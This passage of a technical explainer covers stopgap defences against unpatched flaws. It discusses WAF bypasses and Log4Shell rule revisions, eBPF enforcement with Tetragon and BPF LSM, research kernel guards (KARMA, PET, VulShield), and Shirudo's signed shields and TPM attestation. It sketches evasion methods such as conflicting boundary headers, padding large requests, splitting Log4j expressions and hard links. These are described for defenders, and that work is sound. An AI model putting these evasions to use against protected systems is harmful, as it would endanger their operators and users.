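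Akhavani and colleagues found 1,207 distinct bypasses. This total counts each pairing of WAF and framework separately, and the bypasses fall into 24 classes, so there are far fewer underlying mistakes. In one bypass, the request header contained two conflicting declarations of the marker that separated the form's fields. The WAF used one declaration and read a harmless field, while the application used the other and read the attack. Better rules would not have stopped any of the bypasses, because the WAF never applied its rules to the right text. The researchers built a proxy that enforces the official request format, and it corrected or blocked all the bypasses they had found.

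Attackers can also get past some WAFs with large requests. A WAF holds the body of a request in memory while it inspects it, and many products inspect only the beginning of a large body, so an attacker can fill that part with harmless data and put the attack after it. open-appsec's *Best WAF Solutions in 2026* reports a December 2025 test of ten products against such requests. Five let the requests through, three blocked large requests whether they were malicious or not, and two inspected them completely. One of these two was open-appsec itself, a WAF from Check Point, the security company that ran the test.

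Some attacks never pass through a WAF at the edge of the network. An attacker who discovers the application server's own address can connect to it directly if the server accepts connections from anywhere. Malicious input can also arrive in an email, in a file that a program imports, or from another server inside the company.

### Log4Shell and the revision of rules

Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, became public on 9 December 2021. Log4j interpreted certain expressions in the text it logged, and an attacker could use one of these to make it fetch and run code from another server. The attacker only had to get the expression into text the program would log, such as a search term or the browser's name.

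Graham-Cumming and Martinho report in *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure* that Cloudflare saw the first attack nine minutes after the disclosure. Its records also contained three earlier attempts from 1 December, eight days before anyone could have written a rule from public information. Cloudflare's *CVE-2021-44228* announced three new WAF rules. By 12 December they were blocking an average of 27,439 requests a minute, five times as many as two days earlier.

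Simple rules that looked for the telltale words worked at first. But Log4j's expression language can assemble text from pieces, and attackers soon used it to split up the words so that they appeared in full only after Log4j had processed them. Graham-Cumming and Martinho concluded that WAF makers had to treat any use of the expression syntax as suspicious.

The maintainers of the CRS recorded their own revisions in OWASP CRS's *CRS and Log4j / Log4Shell / CVE-2021-44228* (2021). They already had a rule that caught the known attacks in form fields. It didn't inspect headers, because headers vary so much that strict rules often block legitimate ones, and attackers were using headers. The revisions followed quickly:

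- On 13 December, the maintainers told operators to extend the rule to two headers and, later that day, explained how to extend it to all of them.
- On 14 December, they stopped inspecting request bodies in their proposed new rules after reports of false positives.
- On the morning of 15 December, they published a simpler, more general rule. That evening they added another type of expression and fixed a fault that could have made the rule very slow.
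- On 23 December, they reported that someone had found a way around the new rule. The extended older rule still caught that attack, so they recommended using both.

They had tested the older rule and three of the proposals on 7,500 browser names from a real server and found no false positives, but this test could not reveal problems with request bodies. Google also updated its advice, *Google Cloud Armor WAF rule to help mitigate Apache Log4j vulnerability* (Kiner and Reisfeld, 2021), three times in the post's first six days.

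Log4j version 2.15.0 repaired the original flaw but left a second one, so users had to update again to 2.16.0. *Protection against CVE-2021-45046, the additional Log4j RCE vulnerability* (2021) reports that Cloudflare's existing rules already covered the second flaw, and Google said the same of its own rule. Attackers exploited both flaws with the same kind of expression, so a rule against that expression worked for both. Graham-Cumming and Martinho still urged operators to patch even systems with no internet connection, because the text that a program logs can come from anywhere. The CRS maintainers wrote that their rules could only give operators more time to patch.

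### React2Shell and the Cloudflare outage

The response to the next flaw of this kind, in December 2025, showed that operators could find weak points in their rules faster by paying for reports of them. React2Shell affected React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and let attackers run their own code on the server. Vercel, the company behind the React-based framework Next.js, offered $50,000 for each verified technique that got past its WAF. CyberScoop reports that more than 116 researchers took part and that Vercel paid $1 million for 20 techniques. Vercel said the work helped it block more than 6 million attempts. The 20 techniques show how incomplete the first rules were, though the count of blocked attempts doesn't measure how many attacks got through. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* lists an additional rule for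 bypasses.

Cloudflare's WAF inspected up to 128 kilobytes of a request's body, whereas Next.js accepts 1 megabyte by default. Cloudflare began raising its limit to match, one part of its network at a time. During this work, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing WAF rules couldn't handle the larger size. They switched it off because customers didn't depend on it.

They did this through a different system, which sends a change to every server within seconds. In an older version of Cloudflare's proxy, switching off the tool exposed a programming mistake that had gone unnoticed for years. The proxy tried to use the result of a test it had just skipped, and returned an error instead of the website. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the outage on 5 December lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, and affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of its web traffic.

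The outage weakens OWASP's argument that virtual patches need little testing. A WAF rule doesn't change the application's code, but the WAF is also a program, and every request depends on it. If thousands of sites share one WAF, a mistake made while protecting some of them can take down many others, including sites that don't use React.

In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it now introduces most configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Canonical likewise releases live patches in phases.

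### Detection rates and false alarms

The open-appsec test is the largest recent comparison of WAFs. It used 74,284 malicious inputs and about 1.04 million legitimate requests recorded on 692 real websites. The products ran with the settings their makers supply.

| Product and settings | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| open-appsec, default | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, strict | 97.9% | 25.4% |
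| Microsoft Azure WAF | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| ModSecurity with CRS | 92.3% | 18.6% |
| F5 NGINX App Protect, default | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| AWS WAF, Amazon's rules | 79.9% | 6.0% |
| Cloudflare, both rule sets | 63.5% | 0.06% |

Check Point ran the test and its own product came first, so the ranking deserves some suspicion, although the company has published its data and tools. The two rows for F5's product are more informative, because they compare two settings of the same WAF. The strict setting blocks an additional 7 per cent of the attacks, but raises false positives from about 3 per cent to 25 per cent. The CRS offers a similar choice, with four *paranoia levels*. As OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* explains, each level adds rules to the one below, which makes attacks harder to hide and false alarms more common.

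The CRS maintainers intend the lowest level, which is the default, to cause few false positives, ideally none. At a rate of 18.6 per cent, however, a shop with a million legitimate requests a day would refuse 186,000 of them, compared with 600 at Cloudflare's rate. No company would run a WAF with that many false positives for long without adjusting it, so the figures describe a new installation better than one that somebody has maintained for a year.

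*Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) tested ModSecurity with the default CRS on SQL injection alone. An automated scanner sent 901 malicious inputs to a practice application, and the WAF missed 109, or 12 per cent. That is fairly close to the 8 per cent of mixed attacks it missed in the larger test. The researchers were promoting their own detection system, which did better.

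Both tests measure generic rules against collections of known attacks. A virtual patch for one parameter on one page should cause far fewer false positives, because it doesn't apply to the rest of the site. How many attacks it stops depends on how well its author understands the flaw, and judging by the Log4Shell rules, the first version will probably miss some.

### Attacks on the kernel from inside the machine

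A WAF cannot block most attacks on the kernel. To exploit a typical kernel flaw, an attacker must already be running a program on the machine, and that program attacks through system calls. In the earlier example of the faulty driver, a user passes a 200-byte label directly to the kernel. No web request carries the label, so a WAF cannot inspect it.

A virtual patch can help indirectly if the attacker would first have to break in through a web application. It does not help against someone who already has an account, such as a customer on a shared server or an intruder with a stolen password. A network filter can sometimes block outside attacks on the few kernel flaws that are in packet-handling code. For other kernel flaws, the operator needs a stopgap on the machine itself that can refuse the system call or a later step of the attack.

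## eBPF security tools: denying operations inside the running kernel

Security tools built on eBPF can block a system call, or a later step of an attack, on the machine itself without needing corrected code. How much a tool can prevent depends on when its program runs and what the kernel allows the program to do at that point.

### Reporting, killing and refusing

When an eBPF program detects a forbidden operation, it can respond in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

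| Response | The operation | The process |
|---|---|---|
| Report an event | Goes ahead | Continues |
| Send a kill signal | Often goes ahead | Ends before it returns to user space |
| Override a return value | The hooked function never runs | Gets an error and continues |
| Refuse at a security hook | Stops before it takes effect | Gets an error and continues |

In the live patching example, the hypothetical driver's function `set_label` copies a 200-byte label into a 64-byte field and overwrites the 136 bytes after it. A report of the call reaches the operator after the overwrite. An attacker who has gained control of the kernel by then can switch off the tool and delete its records.

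A kill signal may also come too late, even if the eBPF program sends it before `set_label` has copied any bytes. The kernel marks the signal as pending, continues with the system call, and ends the process just before it returns to user space. The 136 overwritten bytes stay overwritten. If they contain the address of a function that the kernel will call later, another of the attacker's processes can trigger that call.

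Overriding a return value prevents the hooked function from running and returns an error to the caller. The kernel permits this in few places. *Enforcement*, part of the documentation for Tetragon, an open-source tool that Isovalent released in 2022, says that generally only system calls and security checks allow it. `set_label` is neither, but the operator could override the system call that programs use to send requests to the driver. Hooks at that point have two weaknesses. Text arguments such as file names are still in the process's memory when a system call begins, so another thread can change them after the eBPF program checks them and before the kernel reads them. Several system calls may also achieve the same thing, and the rule has to cover them all.

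Falco and Tracee, two other open-source tools, began as detectors that report events, whereas KubeArmor's developers designed it to refuse operations at security hooks. Tetragon can report events, kill processes and override the return values of kernel functions.

### A Tetragon policy line by line

An operator writes a rule for Tetragon as a *policy*, a text file that Tetragon turns into an eBPF program. An example in Tetragon's documentation kills any process that opens the file `/tmp/tetragon`. This is its main part, with explanations after the `#` signs:

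```yaml
kprobes:
- call: "fd_install"        # attach to this kernel function
  syscall: false            # it is internal, not a system call
  args:
  - index: 0                # its first argument...
    type: "int"             # ...is a number
  - index: 1                # its second argument...
    type: "file"            # ...describes an open file
  selectors:
  - matchArgs:
    - index: 1              # take the second argument
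      operator: "Equal"     # and compare its path
      values:
      - "/tmp/tetragon"     # with this one
    matchActions:
    - action: Sigkill       # if they match, kill the process
```

A *kprobe* is a probe that can attach to most functions in the kernel. This one attaches to `fd_install`, which the kernel calls near the end of opening a file. By then the kernel has found the file and checked the user's permissions. `fd_install` enters the file in the process's table of open files under a number that the process later uses to read or write the file.

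The second argument is the address of a kernel structure that describes the file. Because the policy declares the argument's type, Tetragon can find the path in the structure and compare it with the text in the policy. The filter and its action together form a *selector*. According to Tetragon's *Selectors*, a hook can have up to five selectors, which can also filter by the program's path, process number or privileges. A hook without selectors only reports events.

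If a user runs `cat` on the file, Tetragon logs that `cat` started, opened the file and died from a kill signal. The signal stops `cat` from reading the file, because reading takes another system call and the process ends before it can make one. It doesn't stop a program from emptying the file by opening it with the option to do so, since the kernel empties the file before it calls `fd_install`. To prevent that, the policy would have to hook the earlier security check for opening files and override its return value.

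Tetragon's developers warn that the policy is only an illustration and that users can easily get around it, for example with a hard link, which gives the same file a second name. The kernel then opens the same data through a path that the policy doesn't match. The first Log4Shell rules had a similar weakness.

### Refusing at a security hook

Before the kernel opens a file, creates a network socket or starts a program, it runs the checks of a framework called Linux Security Modules (LSM). Security systems such as SELinux have long used these checkpoints, called *LSM hooks*, to refuse operations. Since kernel version 5.7, released in 2020, eBPF programs can attach to them too, through a facility called *BPF LSM*. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020), privileged users can use it to enforce access rules across the whole system.

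eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* gives the example of the hook for new sockets. If the attached program returns 0, the kernel creates the socket. If the program returns an error value, the kernel creates nothing and the process receives the error. All the system calls that lead to an operation normally pass through the same LSM hook, and by then the kernel is working with its own copy of the arguments, so an LSM hook avoids both weaknesses of a hook at the start of a system call.

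Haesbaert, who writes for the software company Elastic, prefers LSM hooks for the company's container security product and considers a kill signal as a fallback for kernels that don't support them. The error an LSM hook returns is usually less disruptive than a kill signal. If a web server with thousands of open connections attempts one forbidden operation, an error may cause only one request to fail, but a kill signal can end every connection.

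Another example in eBPF Docs shows that a rule can easily block too much. The rule attaches to the hook for changes to memory permissions and blocks any such change in the heap, where programs keep much of their data. This stops an attacker who has put machine code in the heap from making it executable. But the rule doesn't check which permissions the process is requesting, so it would also block a harmless request to make part of the heap read-only.

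Cloudflare and Red Hat both used BPF LSM in their responses to Copy Fail, but this only works if the kernel includes BPF LSM and booted with it enabled. Otherwise the operator has to reboot first, which the stopgap was often meant to avoid.

### Live Protect: shields for network switches

Cisco's Live Protect uses Tetragon to shield network switches, which carry traffic between the servers in a data centre. Restarting a switch can cut off the machines connected to it, and its owner needs Cisco to fix its software. Cisco first deployed Live Protect on its Nexus smart switches, and Network World's *Cisco details Live Protect's real-time threat mitigation capabilities* reports its general release for the Nexus 9000 series.

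Cisco first publishes a security advisory that identifies the affected devices and the corrected software, then checks whether a shield can reduce the exposure. If it can, customers receive a validated policy, which they can first observe and then enforce. They are supposed to retire the policy once they have installed the fix. Cisco's *Mitigate Data Center Networking Security without Disruption in Real Time Solution Overview* adds that the Tetragon agent compiles these controls into eBPF policies, and that a central console shows which devices have a given flaw and distributes the shields.

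While a customer runs a shield in monitoring mode, the switch remains exploitable, just as an application does behind a WAF in logging mode. Cisco has an advantage over most others who write such rules because it can test a shield on the same software its customers run. A company with several Linux distributions and kernel versions has to do more of that testing itself.

Cisco describes Live Protect as a temporary shield against a specific vulnerability, not a patch. A shield for a particular flaw is available only for supported products and releases, and only after Cisco has learned of the flaw and validated the policy. Cisco is less careful in its advertising, where it says that Live Protect guards against zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws before a fix exists. A general policy might stop such an attack by chance.

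### Research on guards for known flaws

Tetragon and BPF LSM work best when an attack needs an operation that the kernel already checks. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers built four systems that instead test for the exact condition that triggers a known flaw. In the driver example, such a system would compare the label's length with 64 and allow shorter labels.

*Adaptive Android Kernel Live Patching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) presented KARMA, which places filters on faulty kernel functions in Android phones. The filters are short scripts written in Lua that can read kernel memory but not change it, and an interpreter inside the kernel runs them. If a filter finds malicious input, it makes the function return an error, which the calling code can usually handle.

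One filter blocks a flaw that the tool Towelroot used to take control of phones. The kernel function `futex_requeue` moves waiting threads from one address to another, but did not check that the two addresses were different. The filter returns an error if they are the same.

Chen and colleagues wanted to help owners of phones that manufacturers had stopped updating. In their data from 30 million devices, 30 per cent were still vulnerable to one notorious kernel flaw 14 months after its disclosure. To see whether one filter could serve many models, they collected 1,139 kernels from 520 models. About 80 per cent of the functions found in more than ten kernels had four versions or fewer. KARMA finds the faulty function in each kernel, checks that it behaves like the one the original filter was written for, and adjusts the filter for details such as where data is stored in memory.

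*RapidPatch* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to small embedded devices with as little as 64 kilobytes of memory. The manufacturer builds an eBPF runtime into the device's software. When a flaw appears, a developer rewrites the official fix as an eBPF program, a verifier checks it, and the maintainer installs it. A patch delays the device by less than 8 microseconds on average, and the overall slowdown is below 0.6 per cent. Developers rewrite the fixes by hand, a step that the later system *AutoPatch* was designed to automate.

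KARMA and RapidPatch usually start from an official fix, so they shorten the wait for distribution and installation but not the wait for somebody to write the fix. The two other systems don't need an official fix because they start from the report of a *sanitizer*, a set of extra checks that developers build into a test version of a program. The checks make the program too slow for normal use, but they show exactly where it misuses memory.

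*PET* (Wang, Chen and Zeng, 2023) turns sanitizer reports into eBPF programs in three steps. It first reads the location and type of the error from the report. It then finds the corresponding instruction in the normal kernel, whose machine code differs because it lacks the sanitizer's checks. Finally, it attaches an eBPF program directly before that instruction.

In one example from PET, the kernel writes a zero just past the end of a buffer. Immediately before the write, the eBPF program calculates the address from the processor's registers and compares it with the buffer's limits. If the address is outside them, the program logs the attempt, sends the process a kill signal and skips to the end of the function. The skip is necessary because the signal alone wouldn't stop the write. But leaving a function partway through can cause problems, for instance if it still holds a lock. PET therefore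 records operations such as taking a lock and tries to undo them, but this doesn't always work.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VulShield*, used a kernel module with ordinary probes instead of eBPF, so that their system would also work on old kernels. It covers programs in user space as well as the kernel. They demonstrate it on a driver for amateur radio that had contained a flaw for 16 years. Each call to the function `decode_data` stores three bytes in a 400-byte buffer, whose positions run from 0 to 399, without checking that they fit. VulShield's rule amounts to this:

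```
at the start of decode_data:
if    next free position + 2 >= 400
then  return without running the function
```

The `+ 2` is necessary because the last of the three bytes goes two positions after the first. If the rule compared only the first position with 400, an attacker could still write up to two bytes past the end. VulShield derives the `+ 2` automatically by tracking how the function changes the position.

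### How much these guards cover

| System | Flaws examined | Covered or stopped | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| KARMA | 76 critical flaws in Android kernels | 71 | Under 1% |
| PET | 34 flaws in the Linux kernel | 31; the other 3 had no usable exploit to test | Under 3% for all but one flaw |
| VulShield | 32 flaws in the kernel and other programs | 32, one of them only in part | At most 1.05% |

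The results for PET and VulShield look better than an operator could expect, because the researchers mostly chose flaws they could reproduce and a sanitizer could detect. Li and colleagues also examined the official patches for 1,458 past flaws by hand and judged that VulShield could handle 825 (56.6 per cent). They call this estimate conservative. It is probably more realistic than 32 out of 32, though nobody ran VulShield against these 1,458 flaws.

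Wang and colleagues collected 244 public exploits and write-ups for the Linux kernel from the previous ten years and found that 184 of them (75.4 per cent) used one of the five types of error that PET covers. Attackers favour some types of flaw, so a guard can cover a larger share of exploits than of flaws.

KARMA's figure of 71 out of 76 is the number of flaws for which Chen and colleagues could write a suitable filter. For 49 of them, a filter at the beginning or end of the faulty function was enough. The other 22 needed a filter around a call inside the function. In one camera driver, for example, the dangerous number reaches the kernel only when the function copies data from user space, so a filter at the beginning would have nothing to check. The remaining five flaws required unrestricted changes to the kernel's machine code, which the researchers considered risky enough to need manual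 review.

The slowdown depends on how often the faulty code runs. PET's slowest guard covered a flaw in a function that receives network packets. It slowed the benchmarks by 4.3 per cent on average, but it slowed the Git benchmark by 14.5 per cent and the benchmark for WireGuard, an encrypted network connection, by 11.5 per cent. With the guards for all 34 flaws loaded, most benchmarks ran about 10 per cent slower. There are about three relevant kernel CVEs a day, so an operator who added a guard for each would reach 34 in less than two weeks. Operators therefore have to choose which flaws to guard against and remove each guard soon after installing the fix.

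Wang and colleagues tested stability by running every exploit 100 times and then using the machine for daily work, such as web browsing and video calls. It still worked after more than three months. That is encouraging, but these tasks strain a kernel less than a busy database does.

From a report of a flaw, PET produced a guard in less than five minutes. VulShield took about nine for the radio driver, nearly all of it spent finding the right addresses in the normal kernel. But somebody must first reproduce the flaw on a test version. Li and colleagues note that a guard may miss ways of triggering the flaw that aren't in the report. One kernel flaw in their test combined several errors, and the automatic rule handled only some of them.

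### What hooks cannot reach

LSM hooks cover access decisions, but many flaws occur in other code. No LSM hook lies between the start of `decode_data` and its write past the end of its buffer, so Li and colleagues conclude that a tool limited to LSM hooks can't detect the attack. Such a tool could at most refuse all access to the radio driver, which would stop the attack but also disconnect everyone who uses the radio. On a web server with no radio, this would disconnect nobody, and refusing all access may be the better choice because it is simpler and covers every flaw in the driver.

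Inlining is an obstacle here, as it is in live patching. An inlined function may no longer exist under its own name, which leaves a probe nothing to attach to. In that case, KARMA places the filter on the function that contains the inlined copy. Similarly, if a private function isn't in the kernel's list of symbols, KARMA hooks the function that calls it. A probe on a single instruction can reach inlined code, but the guard's author has to find every copy. VulShield sometimes finds several candidates for the same line of source code.

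Some flaws, such as a *use-after-free*, don't depend on any single bad value. In this type of flaw, the kernel releases a piece of memory but later uses it through a pointer (a stored address) that it should have discarded. An attacker can put something else in that memory in the meantime. Use-after-frees accounted for 37.3 per cent of the exploits that Wang and colleagues collected, more than any other type. VulShield can quarantine released memory until a background scan finds no remaining pointers to it. Scanning about 14 gigabytes took 2.3 seconds. If the quarantine fills up with memory that still has pointers to it, VulShield warns the operator and releases some of it at random, which makes the protection less certain.

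The more precise guards also require more preparation and more trust. PET adds its own functions to the kernel's eBPF facility, so, as Li and colleagues point out, it can't be used on kernels already in service. VulShield avoids that problem by loading a module into the running kernel, but the module, like a live patch, doesn't go through the eBPF verifier. Li and colleagues reduce the risk by fixing what the module can do. Its rules can't write to memory or add code, and it accepts only rules with a valid signature.

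Both systems are designed to stop an attacker who has an ordinary account. An intruder who already has administrator rights can remove the protection before using the exploit, but may no longer need the exploit.

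## How Shirudo builds, signs and loads a mitigation

Shirudo's developers rewrote Tetragon to stop even an intruder with administrator rights from switching off the protection. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Cisco and OpenAI launch Shirudo open-source infrastructure shield to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks* that the two companies released Shirudo as the first part of a wider initiative, the Secure Infrastructure Project.

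Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* (2026) reports that Shirudo's code is under the BSD 2-Clause licence, which allows almost any use, and that the eBPF programs are also available under the GPL, the kernel's own licence. The eBPF programs need the second licence because the kernel accepts only GPL-compatible programs at its LSM hooks.

The software is largely untried. *OpenAI, Cisco Unveil Open Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as not yet production-ready. When Bisi wrote about it four days after the release, he had used it only in Isovalent's online exercise. The French trade publication LeMagIT (2026) noted that it had yet to be tested in real-world conditions. Most public information about its internals comes from its developers.

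### Writing and packaging an upatch

Shirudo distributes signed sets of related eBPF programs, metadata and *maps*, the tables where eBPF programs keep data. Each set is called an *upatch*, short for micropatch. An upatch that blocks exploitation of one flaw is called a *shield*. The operator builds and signs upatches on one system, and the protected machines, called *targets*, load them.

In the driver example, a user sets a label by sending the driver a request through the system call `ioctl`. A shield could refuse that request at the LSM hook for `ioctl`:

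```c
SEC("lsm/file_ioctl")                  /* the hook to attach to */
int BPF_PROG(block_label, struct file *file,
             unsigned int cmd, unsigned long arg)
{
        if (cmd == WIDGET_SET_LABEL)   /* the request that leads to set_label */
                return -EPERM;         /* refuse it */
        return 0;                      /* allow all other requests */
}
```

This shield rejects every label, including harmless short ones. It can't reliably check the length because the kernel has not yet copied the label from the user's memory. On recent kernels, requests from 32-bit programs pass through a separate hook, so a real shield would need a second eBPF program to handle them. The same upatch can hold both eBPF programs and a map that counts the rejections.

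The operator lists the files needed for the build in a text file called a *Beefile*. The finished package contains the upatch, a manifest describing it, and any supporting files. Fastabend and colleagues often include a *reproducer*, a program that triggers the flaw, so testers can check whether the shield stops it. When the operator marks a new version in the source repository, an automated process builds the package and publishes it to a registry that follows the Open Container Initiative (OCI) standard. Many companies already run such registries to store container images.

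Operators can run a shield in monitoring mode before enforcing it. They also approve each shield before it goes live, according to Zorz (2026), in *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo*. Wheatley reports that AI agents can deploy signed shields in milliseconds, but that can only refer to loading, because writing, testing and approving a shield take longer, and the target still has to fetch it. Fastabend and colleagues consider 24 hours too long for the whole process when a flaw is critical.

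### Signing a program that changes as it loads

A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since the holder of a private key signed it. But an eBPF program normally changes between the developer's machine and the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* gives several reasons, including that a field in a kernel data structure may be in a different position on another kernel version, and that each map receives a new number whenever a tool creates it. The loading tool writes these values into the program, so a signature over the original file would not match the adjusted program, and the operator can't sign the adjusted program in advance.

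The kernel's solution is to have the operator sign a second eBPF program, the *loader*, which carries the shield as data and makes the adjustments itself. Neither the loader nor its data changes on the way to the kernel. Loading takes six steps:

1. A tool on the target puts the data into a map that only this loader may use, then freezes the map so that no process can alter it.
2. The tool passes the loader to the kernel, with the signature and the number of the *keyring* (a set of trusted keys) to check it against.
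3. The kernel joins the loader's instructions and the frozen data, and checks the signature over both.
4. An LSM hook runs, at which a security program can refuse the loader.
5. The verifier checks the loader like any other eBPF program.
6. The loader runs, adjusts the shield to the kernel and loads it. The verifier checks the adjusted shield too.

By default, the kernel records the result of the signature check but still accepts unsigned programs. Shirudo adds the rule at step 4 that rejects them. The signing mechanism also supports ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

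### Choosing the machines

The operator publishes a numbered list of operations called a tree manifest. Each entry adds or deletes an upatch and has a *selector* that determines which machines it applies to. It also gives the package's location and its digest, a fingerprint that the target machine can use to check that it received the right file. The operator can only append to the list, so to withdraw an upatch, they add a delete operation.

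A company with two kernel builds might have this list:

| No. | Operation | Selector | Upatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Add | Every machine | Label shield |
| 42 | Add | Kernel build `a1f3` | Overflow detector for `a1f3` |
| 43 | Add | Kernel build `77c0` | Overflow detector for `77c0` |
| 44 | Delete | Kernel build `a1f3` | Overflow detector for `a1f3` |

The hypothetical detector attaches to the copying instruction inside `set_label` to reveal any oversized label that gets past the shield. That instruction is in a different place in each build, so each build needs its own detector. The shield attaches to a named LSM hook, and one version works on both builds.

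Each target stores the number of the last operation it processed. A machine with build `77c0` that stopped at 41 would read the next three entries, skip 42 and 44, and load the detector in 43. Once that machine runs a corrected kernel, its build identifier changes and the detector no longer applies, but the label shield still does. The shield would keep rejecting labels until the operator added an operation to delete it.

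Targets themselves fetch the list and the packages, so Shirudo needs no open network port that an attacker could probe. But a new shield reaches a machine only when the machine next checks the list. Someone who took over the registry could not alter a signed upatch undetected, but might be able to hold back new ones.

### Loading, recording and removing

Shirudo starts early in the boot process. By default, the kernel's keyring for eBPF is empty and closed to new keys, so the operator sets a boot option that leaves it open. The system's start-up software then adds the operator's public key and closes the keyring. Next, Shirudo attaches its own LSM program, which controls all use of the `bpf` system call, and loads the upatches that apply to the machine. For testing, a staging mode accepts a key from an ordinary user keyring instead.

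Each time Shirudo starts, loads an upatch or unloads one, it adds the event to a log and to a register in the machine's TPM. Software can't set this register to a value of its choice. It can only extend it:

```
new value = hash(old value + digest of the event)
```

The result depends on every event and their order. If an intruder deletes the line "unloaded label shield" from the log, replaying the remaining lines gives a different value from the one in the TPM. In a process called *attestation*, an operator can request the value signed by the TPM, replay the log on another machine, and compare the logged upatches with those the company published.

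Shirudo also compares the log with the TPM before each operation. If they don't match, it refuses the operation and treats the machine as tainted. An intruder with administrator rights and access to the TPM might be able to exploit this check by extending the register with a meaningless event, which would make Shirudo refuse to load new shields. To prevent this, Shirudo would have to block other programs from accessing the register.

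Removing a shield is simpler than removing a live patch because the kernel detaches the eBPF program from its hook and doesn't have to move running tasks between versions of a function. A reboot removes all eBPF programs, and Shirudo loads the current ones at the next start.

The signature does not yet cover this whole life cycle. The signed loader returns the loaded program to user space, where Shirudo attaches it to its hook. Fastabend and colleagues want the signed loader to attach it as well, and want detaching and unloading to happen inside the kernel. Until then, an operator has to trust Shirudo's user-space program to attach, detach and unload the mitigation.

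### Blocking, replacing and observing

Isovalent's three kinds of mitigation (blocking a path, replacing code and adding visibility) are at different stages. Blocking works now at LSM hooks. In an experiment with 489 flaws, the developers had verified 30 mitigations by October 2026. They also plan to increase the number of kernel functions whose return value an eBPF program can change, which requires changes to the kernel build. A shield could then attach to `set_label` itself and return an error only if the length exceeded 64. This would be as precise as the live patch if the compiler had not inlined the function.

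A mitigation can replace code in a Java program. The compiler turns Java source into *bytecode*, instructions for the Java virtual machine (JVM), and the JVM allows an add-on called a Java agent to change them. Linuxiac reports that Shirudo changes bytecode where eBPF isn't effective, as OpenAI and Cisco did in a test to protect the search engine Elasticsearch. In the kernel, an eBPF program can skip certain functions or change their results, but it can't replace a function with arbitrary code, so an operator who needs to do that still needs a live patch.

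Accounts differ on when a Java upatch takes effect. According to Bisi, a JVM configured for Shirudo loads it at startup. Zorz writes that the team attached the test shield to a running process. Java permits both methods, but a service that can load shields only at startup has to restart for each new one.

Upatches can also already report monitoring data, such as the number of connections they allowed and denied. A small script converts the counts to OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data, and Shirudo sends them to the company's monitoring system. Upatches don't have to address a specific flaw. Linuxiac lists general hardening and confining containers and AI agents among the intended uses.

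### Keeping an administrator out

*Root*, the Linux administrator account, can ordinarily detach any eBPF program and load new ones, which might read other users' data or hide an intruder's processes. Fastabend and colleagues write that Shirudo is meant to withstand an untrusted root user who tampers with eBPF.

The LSM program loaded at boot refuses eBPF programs without a valid signature, whoever tries to load them, and root can't get around this by adding a key to the closed keyring. Shirudo protects its own files and attached programs with a label, `security.bpf.shirudo`. The label is stored as an *extended attribute*, which is data that belongs to a file but is separate from its contents. Only programs with the label can assign it or access objects that have it. Hard links help an attacker against Tetragon's example policy but not against Shirudo, because the label stays with the file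 under any name. A recent kernel addition also labels new files before other processes can see them.

These measures protect only eBPF and Shirudo's own files. An intruder with root access can still copy a database or stop a web server. Java upatches are less secure because Shirudo verifies them in user space and the kernel doesn't check their signatures. The intruder might also restart the Java service without the shield.

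Root may also have other ways into the kernel. On many systems, root can load a kernel module, and a malicious module could remove Shirudo's hooks. Linux can require signed modules and block direct changes to kernel memory, but the operator needs to turn these settings on. Someone who can edit the boot options could reboot without Shirudo, or leave the keyring open and add another key. A TPM can also record boot options, so an operator who checks the attestation could detect the change.

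### Verifier bugs and stolen keys

eBPF adds to the kernel's attack surface. If the verifier wrongly accepts a program that writes outside its permitted memory, whoever loaded the program may gain control of the kernel. Kernel developers once hoped to let ordinary users load eBPF programs, but Singh, in *BPF Signing*, recounts that this goal faded after researchers discovered side-channel attacks, which infer secret data from effects such as timing. Loading usually requires special privileges now.

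Shirudo reduces the danger from verifier bugs. The LSM hook runs before most of the verifier's work, so the kernel rejects an unsigned program before it can exploit a bug there. The signature check runs even earlier, so an attacker could still reach a flaw in that code.

A signed shield can still be harmful. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a signature establishes "origin and integrity, not safety". If the operator signs a shield that refuses all network connections, every selected machine will load it. The signature requirement also doesn't protect against flaws elsewhere in the kernel. An attacker who takes over the kernel through one of these can alter the keyring, the labels and the LSM program. Shields can block known flaws, but a single unreported flaw could be enough to disable every shield.

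A thief with the operator's private key could sign a program that records passwords. The verifier would probably accept it, because a program can read such data without breaking the verifier's memory rules. The thief would still have to get the program onto a target, either by publishing it through the company's registry or by using existing root access. Attestation could later reveal an upatch that the company never published. The kernel closes the keyring during boot, so replacing the stolen key would probably require rebooting every target.

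The private key doesn't have to be on the target machines, which helps. When programs must be signed on the machine itself, Singh suggests a temporary key that a central service authorises and the machine destroys after use.

The build system needs as much protection as the key. If the automated build has access to the private key, anyone who can start a build can effectively sign an upatch. Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains the kernel's eBPF code, similarly argued in 2025 that signing is pointless without a trusted build system.

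### The dispute over BPF signing

Starovoitov's remark came from a long argument over what the kernel should check, which Alden (2025) covered in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*. Singh's design, which went into Linux 6.18, had the kernel check only the loader's signature. The loader contained a hash of its data and used it to check the data when it ran.

Blaise Boscaccy proposed that the kernel check both. Paul Moore, who maintains the LSM framework, supported him. They objected that the LSM hook ran before the loader had checked its data, so a security module could record a load as successful moments before it failed. That is a serious fault for companies that need a strict audit trail. Moore also wanted operators to be free to set their own policies without justifying each one to the eBPF developers.

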